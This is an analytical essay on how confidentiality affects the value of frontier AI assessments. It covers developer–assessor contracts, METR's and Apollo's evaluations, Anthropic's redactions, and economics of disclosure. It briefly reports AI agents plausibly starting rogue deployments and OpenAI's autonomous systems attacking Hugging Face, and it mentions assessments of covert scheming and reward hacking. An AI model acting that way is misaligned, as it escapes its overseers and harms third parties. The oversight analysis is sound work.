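# Private Advice or Public Assurance: What Confidential Findings Do to the Value of AI Assessments

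## Private advice, public assurance and the value of a finding

In an AI assessment, assessors examine an AI model, or the company that builds it, to learn how the model behaves and whether the company's claims about it are true. They may try to get the model to help with a cyberattack, read the company's security records, or interview the staff who decide on releases. A finding is an assessor's conclusion about a particular problem or claim. A company can publish a finding while keeping the evidence behind it, such as test logs or source code, secret.

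Some assessments are advice to managers, who want to hear about a weakness before anyone else does and who own the findings. Penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a company's computers to look for weaknesses, usually work this way. Other assessments, such as the yearly audit of a company's accounts, exist because investors, customers or a government want to know whether they can believe what the company tells them. The same person could run the same tests in either role, but the role determines who may read the result and therefore who can act on it.

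### Three parties or two

Accountants have worked out this distinction most fully. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts, defines an assurance engagement as having at least three parties: a practitioner (the assessor), a responsible party (the company that answers for whatever is being examined) and the intended users of the report. The assessor gathers enough evidence to reach a conclusion meant to make the users more confident in the information they have been given. The company may be one of those users, but it cannot be the only one. ICAEW, the English accountancy institute, explains more plainly to its members that the users are typically the people who receive the company's services, assets or information.

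Advisory work, which the IAASB calls consulting, needs only an adviser and a client, who agree on the scope. The work is generally "only for the use and benefit of the client". In an assurance engagement, the company may choose which claims to submit, but the assessor decides which tests to run, how many and when, and may have to add more if something unexpected turns up. If the company blocks evidence the assessor needs, the assessor cannot give a clean conclusion.

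Internal auditors, who examine an organisation for its own board and managers, also long distinguished assurance from consulting by the number of parties. *Two-way Mapping* (2024), a comparison of old and new rules by the Institute of Internal Auditors, reproduces the 2017 wording, under which assurance generally had three participants (the owner of the process, the auditor and the user) and consulting had two. The 2024 rules drop this count and define assurance as a statement intended to raise stakeholders' confidence, and advisory services as advice "without providing assurance". The new definitions cover much the same work as the old ones but classify it by purpose rather than audience.

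Advice can be as rigorous as assurance. The IAASB lets an assessor apply all its principles for a company that will be the sole reader, provided the report states that its use is restricted to that company. The danger is that a reader will mistake one for the other, so a report on advisory work should avoid the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" where they would mislead. The IIA's December 2025 guide, *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, describes a disclaimer that some audit departments add to their advice: "No assurance is provided herein." Without it, stakeholders might rely on the document or misjudge how much work went into it.

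The IAASB also does not allow an assessor who has accepted an assurance engagement to convert it into something else without reasonable justification. The justifications it mentions include a change in what the users need, but not an embarrassing result. The assessor may not disregard the evidence already gathered.

### The ladder of readers

A finding can be shared with wider and wider audiences, from management to the board, a regulator, selected customers and finally the public. Each step adds people who know about the problem, and they usually have different powers and different things to lose.

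Management can repair the flaw or delay the product, and the board can overrule management. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require the head of internal audit to report results to both. When managers have accepted a risk beyond what the organisation is willing to bear, the head of internal audit raises it with senior management and, if it stays unresolved, with the board, which decides what to do. Getting a finding outside the organisation is harder, because the head of internal audit must seek the advice of lawyers or senior management as required before releasing a final report, unless the law provides otherwise.

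A regulator may be able to compel a repair. Selected customers, who typically read under a confidentiality agreement, can refuse to buy the product or limit what they use it for. The IAASB accommodates both groups through restricted-use reports and gives bankers and regulators as examples of users who ask for assurance for a specific purpose. Assurance therefore need not be public, because a report that only a regulator and a bank may read still has its three parties.

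When a report stays within one organisation, counting the parties does not clearly separate assurance from advice. The IAASB accepts that the responsible party and the users may belong to the same organisation, as when a supervisory board seeks assurance about information from the executive board. It even allows senior managers to be the users of a report on their subordinates. For an AI company's claims, it is sensible to draw the line between management, which makes the claims, and the board, which has to judge them. A report to management alone would then count as advice, however rigorous the tests.

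Readers outside the assessed company generally get less detail. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Readers of the shorter versions can still learn the conclusion, but they have to take more of the reasoning on trust.

### Evaluations, system cards and internal audit

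Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models; Brundage and colleagues include any that are no more than a year behind the best. They define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. Typically, the assessor gives the model a series of tasks and records how far it gets. The research organisation METR uses this method to test for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and the firm Irregular for skill at cyberattacks. Verification is the narrower task of checking whether one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

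A score alone is not assurance. It resembles what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, in which the practitioner runs tests agreed with the client and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. Someone, usually the developer, still has to judge whether the score shows that the model is safe enough to release.

The public mostly learns of such results from system cards, in which developers describe a model's behaviour and risks. Brundage and colleagues observe that these cards frequently refer to outside tests, some of which drew on non-public information. But how much of the assessor's own account readers see depends on the assessor's contract with the developer.

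Internal audit, by contrast, has deep access and few readers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe it as a function that checks an organisation's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. It is standard at listed companies, banks and public bodies. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance of any kind at frontier AI companies covered the whole company; it covered particular model capabilities and security certificates. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI moves towards company-wide assurance. Its signatories must assign responsibility for assessing their own handling of systemic risk and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they may choose who does the work.

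Such auditors face trade-offs in choosing what to examine. Audits of the model itself examine the source of the danger directly, but their findings go out of date quickly because users keep inventing new ways around the safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems (access controls, monitoring, protection against theft of the model) stay valid for longer. Audits of governance, meaning who may approve a release and on what information, are the cheapest and stay valid the longest, but they can miss failures in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. Timing is a further difficulty. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit would span about three of them.

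The choice of auditor affects confidentiality. Employees can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence, particularly when nobody else sees the findings. An outside firm looks more independent, but giving it access is riskier. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in specialists. Their example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR worked mainly from the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protected secrets but required METR to trust the answers. Internal audit hardly exists at AI companies yet, so the case for it reasonably rests on professional standards and the example of other industries.

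### What a finding is worth

Information has social value only through the decisions it changes, so knowing about a flaw does not by itself make anyone safer. Accountants use a version of this test. For the IAASB, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the intended users. According to the IAASB's fact sheet *Sustainability Assurance ISSA 5000* (2025), assurance under the board's newest standard should raise users' trust in the information they use to make decisions. The standard applies to reporting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, according to the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025).

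A finding about an AI model can affect the decisions of several groups. The developer decides whether to repair, delay or release the model. Customers decide whether to buy it and what to trust it with, regulators whether to intervene, and rival developers whether to look for the same flaw in their own products. Voters decide what rules they want. Brundage and colleagues add investors and insurers, some of whom exclude AI-related harm from their policies because they lack good information. Favourable findings matter too, since a credible clean report may persuade a hospital to adopt a tool it would otherwise have left alone.

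To see the effect of confidentiality, suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of containing a serious flaw. If unfixed, the flaw will cause harm of 10 to the developer and 90 to other people, in any unit. A test detects the flaw whenever it exists and never raises a false alarm. Without the test, the developer releases the model as it is, and the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Assume the developer considers only its own interests.

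If the repair costs 5, a developer that learns of the flaw in private will pay for it to avoid losing 10. Society saves 100 and spends 5, so the finding is worth 0.2 × 95 = 19, before subtracting the cost of the test. Outsiders receive most of the benefit without seeing the finding. Confidentiality works best in cases like this, and they do occur. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by British and American government institutes that identified safety issues, which the developers addressed before release.

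Now suppose the repair costs 20. The developer will not spend that much to save itself 10, so it files the report and releases the model with the flaw. The finding is worth 0, although a repair would have spared the world 100. Suppose instead that the assessor publishes the finding, and a developer that leaves the flaw unrepaired would lose another 30 in sales and lawsuits. Leaving the flaw now costs the developer 40, so it makes the repair, and the finding is worth 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16.

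| Repair cost | Finding | Developer's choice | Value to developer | Value to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Private | Repairs | +1 | +18 | 19 |
| 20 | Private | Leaves the flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | Public | Repairs | −2 | +18 | 16 |

The developer's column explains much of the politics. At a repair cost of 20, publication leaves the developer 2 worse off on average than a private finding does, and outsiders 18 better off. A developer that expects publication may therefore prefer not to run the test. The example leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the test takes place.

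Suppose instead that the developer stands to lose 90 and outsiders 10, with the same probability of a flaw, the same total harm of 100 and the same repair cost of 20. The developer now repairs after a private finding, so that finding is worth the full 16 and publication adds nothing. Confidentiality does the most damage when the harm falls on others. In general, a private finding leads to repair when the repair costs less than the developer's own loss, but repair is worthwhile for society whenever it costs less than everyone's combined loss. Secrecy does damage when the repair cost falls between these two losses, which differ by exactly the harm to outsiders.

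Publication does not always close that gap, and it can also prompt repairs that cost more than the harm they prevent. If a repair costs 60 and publication costs the developer only 40, the developer leaves the flaw in place. The finding then has value only if other readers can protect themselves. If customers could halve the outside harm by spending 5 on precautions, they would save a net 40, and publication would be worth 0.2 × 40 = 8, provided the 30 the developer lost went to competitors rather than being lost altogether. If a public outcry would cost the developer 120, however, it would make a repair costing 110 to prevent harm of 100, and the finding would have negative value.

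The intermediate rungs of the ladder matter for the same reason. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may ignore even a repair costing 5. If the board hears of the finding from its internal auditors, it will order the repair, because the company stands to lose 10, and this recovers the whole 19. If the repair costs 20, a board that counts only the company's losses will decline it, as management did. A regulator with the power to order that repair could secure the same 16 as publication would, even if the public never saw the finding.

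## Who decides what is published from frontier AI assessments

How widely a finding is shared depends mainly on the contract between the developer and the assessor. The contract determines who owns the results, whether the developer must approve a report before publication, and whether the assessor may tell readers that something has been left out. Companies and assessors have disclosed many of these terms since late 2025. The terms have generally moved in the assessors' favour, though unevenly.

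### OpenAI's right of approval

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) covers three kinds of work: independent tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, reviews of OpenAI's test methods, and trials in which experts use the model for realistic tasks from their field. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all of them regardless of what they find, and some decline.

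One excerpt allows the assessor to use its results for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, if it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission, and if OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication. Confidential information includes models not yet available to the public, their output, and any work the assessor creates with those models.

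A model counts as unreleased if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed date of publication. Suppose an assessor finds in July that an unreleased model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. The finding is confidential at that point. If OpenAI releases the model in August, this part of the definition no longer covers the finding, though OpenAI must still approve the text. If OpenAI keeps the model in-house because of what the assessor found, the finding stays confidential. Under such a clause, the public is more likely to hear about problems in models it can use than about problems that stopped a release.

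Another excerpt treats all of the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor who signed it could not tell readers, without permission, what the contract prevented it from publishing. A more lenient excerpt lifts confidentiality from most information after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the publicly available version of a model. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and does not match them to particular assessors.

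OpenAI says it reviews publications to check confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause does not limit it to those grounds. As worded, the clause could let OpenAI refuse to approve an accurate report that contained no confidential information, and the public might never learn of the refusal.

METR appears to have removed little from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said the cuts were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. According to Sato, none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and it was reasonable for a company to review a public report that nobody intended as robust formal oversight. His account is reassuring about GPT-5, but it also implies that a report produced under these terms should not be treated as oversight.

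OpenAI sometimes publishes what it did with private advice. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it ran experiments to see how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. It asked outside assessors to review the method, recorded which of their recommendations it adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. Readers therefore learn what happened to the advice from OpenAI's own account.

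### METR's pilot with four companies

METR obtained more freedom in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents used inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission, which it calls a rogue deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process with unusual frankness.

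Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four.

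The companies had no right to approve that public report. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR describes this as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

Each company could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. Until it approved non-public information for the report, it could withdraw silently for any reason, so outsiders cannot rule out that a fifth company joined and left. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective, and that the companies removed a number of interesting details supporting its key claims without any note in the text.

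METR also held back voluntarily. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, so it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. METR mentions these omissions in a passage about its relationships with the companies. Any careful author would drop such claims, but readers cannot know whether METR would also have dropped equally weak favorable ones. A commenter on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

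METR published unwelcome conclusions despite the relationship. It reported that internal agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, although they lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust. In May 2026, METR also said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of problems with its sample size, questions and framing.

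The pilot's publication terms did not become a minimum for later work. In September 2026 METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text for the system card. The evidence came mainly from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR added a few tests of its own over ten working days. Readers therefore have to check who controlled the wording of each METR document, even when two documents are about the same company.

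### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The details alarmed the field, and Anthropic pledged to admit embedded assessors with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

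Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 13, gives the fullest set of terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining how well the company's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. Its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI must approve the staff in advance and will supply computing power, devices and desks, but Transluce takes no payment.

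Transluce may ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will receive it before release and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can go beyond its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

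The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Disclosing the assessment's limits cannot fully make up for this. METR's pilot concerned the risks from models that companies use internally, which can cause trouble before any customer has seen them. If Transluce finds a serious flaw in such a model, the public report will omit it. The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, so the flaw should at least reach people who can overrule management. The committee will therefore get fuller assurance than the public.

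Apollo Research agreed to different terms, which are reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward this behavior, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The arrangement resembles an accountant's assurance engagement. Apollo will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations.

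OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. This right is narrower than the open-ended approval clause of 2025. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for logs that confirm it. If it found none, it could ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo would be allowed to report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and honest mistakes. It also means that when no other evidence exists, an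 employee's damaging statement can be published only if OpenAI confirms it, and readers who learn of a refusal may still not learn what the employee said.

METR's role is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access, and it has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

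Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, produces its assessments primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, according to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and by the accountants' definitions it is mainly an advisory engagement. The work may well be useful, but OpenAI announced it together with Apollo's and called both embedded assessment, so readers could easily take them for the same kind of check.

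### The dispute over access

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who doubts management's account therefore has little chance of telling Apollo in private.

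OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can follow a procedure to obtain statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

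The two sides disagree more about the standard than about the facts. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a voluntary step with credible partners, but found that they did not meet Altman's commitment. He observed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord, without mentioning the September pledge. Access on request also has a practical weakness, because an assessor can only ask for documents it suspects exist, whereas an employee may come across them in a colleague's message. Von Arx made a similar point about interviews, which help an assessor find its blind spots.

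OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety, earlier in the autumn, had already raised doubts about the programme. The three later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. NPR gives no reason for the dismissals and reports no evidence that the employees' views on outside assessment led to them. The episode illustrates how much an assessor relies on its contact inside the company, who knows which records exist and, in Transluce's case, hears every complaint first.

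### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had wide access when it studied Anthropic in the same autumn, but it had to publish under a redaction right. It wanted to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, progress could move too fast for the people responsible for overseeing it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews. METR took no money, although Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR described its access to internal data as unprecedented, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access covered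 measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

METR's access still had limits. It could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, although it was more open than METR expected. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

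Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

The main public support for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, twelve months bring about as much progress as 23 months did before.

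Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

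METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR considered this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. If the pace has doubled and the 80 percent figure is right, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

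The news agency AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower and concerned tasks with clear specifications. Such tasks are the easiest to grade, but much of the open-ended work in a research laboratory lacks clear specifications.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the report's findings depended significantly on the missing material, and it did so at the top of the report. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed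 at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information that Anthropic wanted to protect.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important conclusion for anyone planning ahead, since a bottleneck such as a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop a doubling from turning into a tripling. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot follow how METR reached its conclusion.

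Some of the weakest evidence was made public. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher said that colleagues now tried far more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Such remarks are vivid and easy to quote, so readers who can't see the training data may give them more weight than METR did.

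Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it published only the arguments it was free to make, and that a stronger case exists. METR did find the redacted material more informative than the published evidence, but it cautioned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Publishing all of it might have narrowed the disagreement among outsiders or shown them how much room for disagreement there was.

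Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Brinsa notes that METR recorded this rationale without endorsing it and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

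### Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report

The same project gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a company's public and private statements. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR a fuller, private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

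The public sentence fairly stated the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's own safety policy uses a factor of two in its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. Someone who read only the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was still below a factor of two, while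 the private version suggested that it might already be above it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, which speaks well of the arrangement. But the review appeared on November 5, nearly four months after the date it concerned. That is about one generation of models at the pace of major releases that Gomez and colleagues estimate.

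METR had read both versions of a report before, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in October 2025. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR commented publicly on the redaction decisions. An assessor who has read both versions can warn readers that a cut changes the meaning of a passage, even if it isn't allowed to reveal the missing words. Without such a reader, the public would probably never have learned how the August versions differed.

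### A parliamentary committee asks for the full text

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's complete report. He gave the company until December 4 to provide it or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee either the full report or the redacted passages. In a letter on the committee's website, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. White gave one reason for all the redactions, which was that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White wrote, "We accept that this makes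 it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there might be a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of a publication, but argued that this did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier AI companies put competition with their peers above public safety.

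White's letter answers the second request, for a confidential copy, together with the question of publication. Publication would show the information to every rival, while a confidential copy would go to a small group of legislators who do not build AI models. The letter does not explain why giving them a copy would help competitors. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and whether trade secrets justify such caution is a question about the harms of publication in general. Few people have access to the unredacted report already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had not seen it when she wrote about the report.

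If the committee obtained a copy, a second body, not chosen by Anthropic, could judge whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence and whether the redactions went further than secrecy required, though the public still could not read that evidence. Similarly, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea.

### What a reader can check

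Members of the public can still use METR's report to see how the estimate changes with the assumptions, notice that 1.4 and 1.9 come from different sets of models, and ask whether "about twice" fairly summarizes a range from 1.1 to 2.9. They can also compare the conclusion with Anthropic's stated policy. Cotra did this using only public documents and judged that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock market listing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

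The measurements are harder to test. Mowshowitz points out that scores from released models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Scores from unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely, but outsiders cannot run those models, and METR did not run them for this assessment. Readers who accept the result are therefore trusting both METR's analysis and the figures behind it, which Anthropic produced about itself.

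Anthropic's agreement with the conclusions provides some support, since the company has seen everything, but it is not an independent check. A fast rate of improvement may worry regulators and please investors, so it is difficult to say which way the company's interests would bias its answer. METR's judgement is more credible because it has criticised Anthropic in public and disclosed that the team did not fully agree. However, these are reasons to trust the assessor, and someone who distrusts METR cannot settle the matter by looking at the evidence.

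METR knows what Anthropic removed and can describe its general subject, but readers cannot check the stated reason for the redactions against the missing text. Every removed passage might have helped a competitor, or some might mainly have embarrassed Anthropic. Nor can readers test the claim that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, because weighing AI against hiring and other explanations depended partly on evidence that remains hidden.

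How much this matters depends on the decision. A committee deciding whether to investigate can act on a credible conclusion alone, as Byrne's did. A legislature that wants to regulate the pace of research needs more than a conclusion. White mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. If a law set the limit at 1.5 times the old pace, Anthropic would comply under some of METR's methods of calculation and exceed the limit under others. Anthropic has removed much of the evidence that persuaded most of METR's team to settle on a figure near two.

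## Whether confidentiality makes companies look harder for problems

Anthropic's redactions hid evidence that METR had already gathered, but a company that expects bad news can also avoid looking for evidence in the first place. Frontier AI developers still decide whether to order most outside tests, so forcing them to publish the results could lead them to order fewer tests, leaving the public with fewer results. Economists have studied this argument for confidentiality since the 1980s. They find that whether it holds depends on what a company can do with a finding and whether it is allowed to refuse the test.

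### When a seller would rather not know

The starkest result comes from a 1985 model by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, in which a seller does not know the quality of its product but can find out with a free test. According to the summary in *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020), the seller tests and publishes everything if it may choose whether to publish, but does not test if it must publish the results.

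In an example from Haghpanah and colleagues, an asset is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither the owner nor the buyers know which. If owners must publish any test result, buyers know that an owner who publishes nothing has not tested, so they pay the average value, 0.5. An owner who tests receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 0.5. Testing therefore gains the owner nothing on average, and an owner who pays a fee for the test can expect to lose money.

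Suppose the owner may stay silent and buyers cannot see whether a test took place. If buyers still paid 0.5 to a silent owner, the owner could test in secret, publish a 1 and hide a 0, and receive 0.75 on average. Buyers expect this and pay less for silence, which gives the owner more reason to test. Haghpanah and colleagues describe the owner as "trapped by market expectations". The owner receives 0.5 on average, minus the fee. The owner would do better by promising not to test, but buyers cannot check such a promise.

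The trap works only if buyers cannot see which test the seller chose. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that if they could, and testing cost money, the seller would prefer no test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about the people who rely on the evidence, who do at least as well when they cannot observe the search for it. By this reasoning, letting companies leave METR's pilot unnoticed had a benefit as well as a drawback, since it gave them less to fear from joining.

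More testing is not always better, however. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes information that can raise the value of the thing sold from mere foreknowledge. In the example above, the test only settles who gains from the sale, so society wastes the fee. Shavell concluded that sellers investigate too much when disclosure is voluntary, and that it is desirable to require them to disclose. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) cites the same paper for the warning that such a duty may reduce testing. For example, a drug company may limit its studies of side effects. Both readings are correct, because Shavell thought some of the lost testing was not worth doing.

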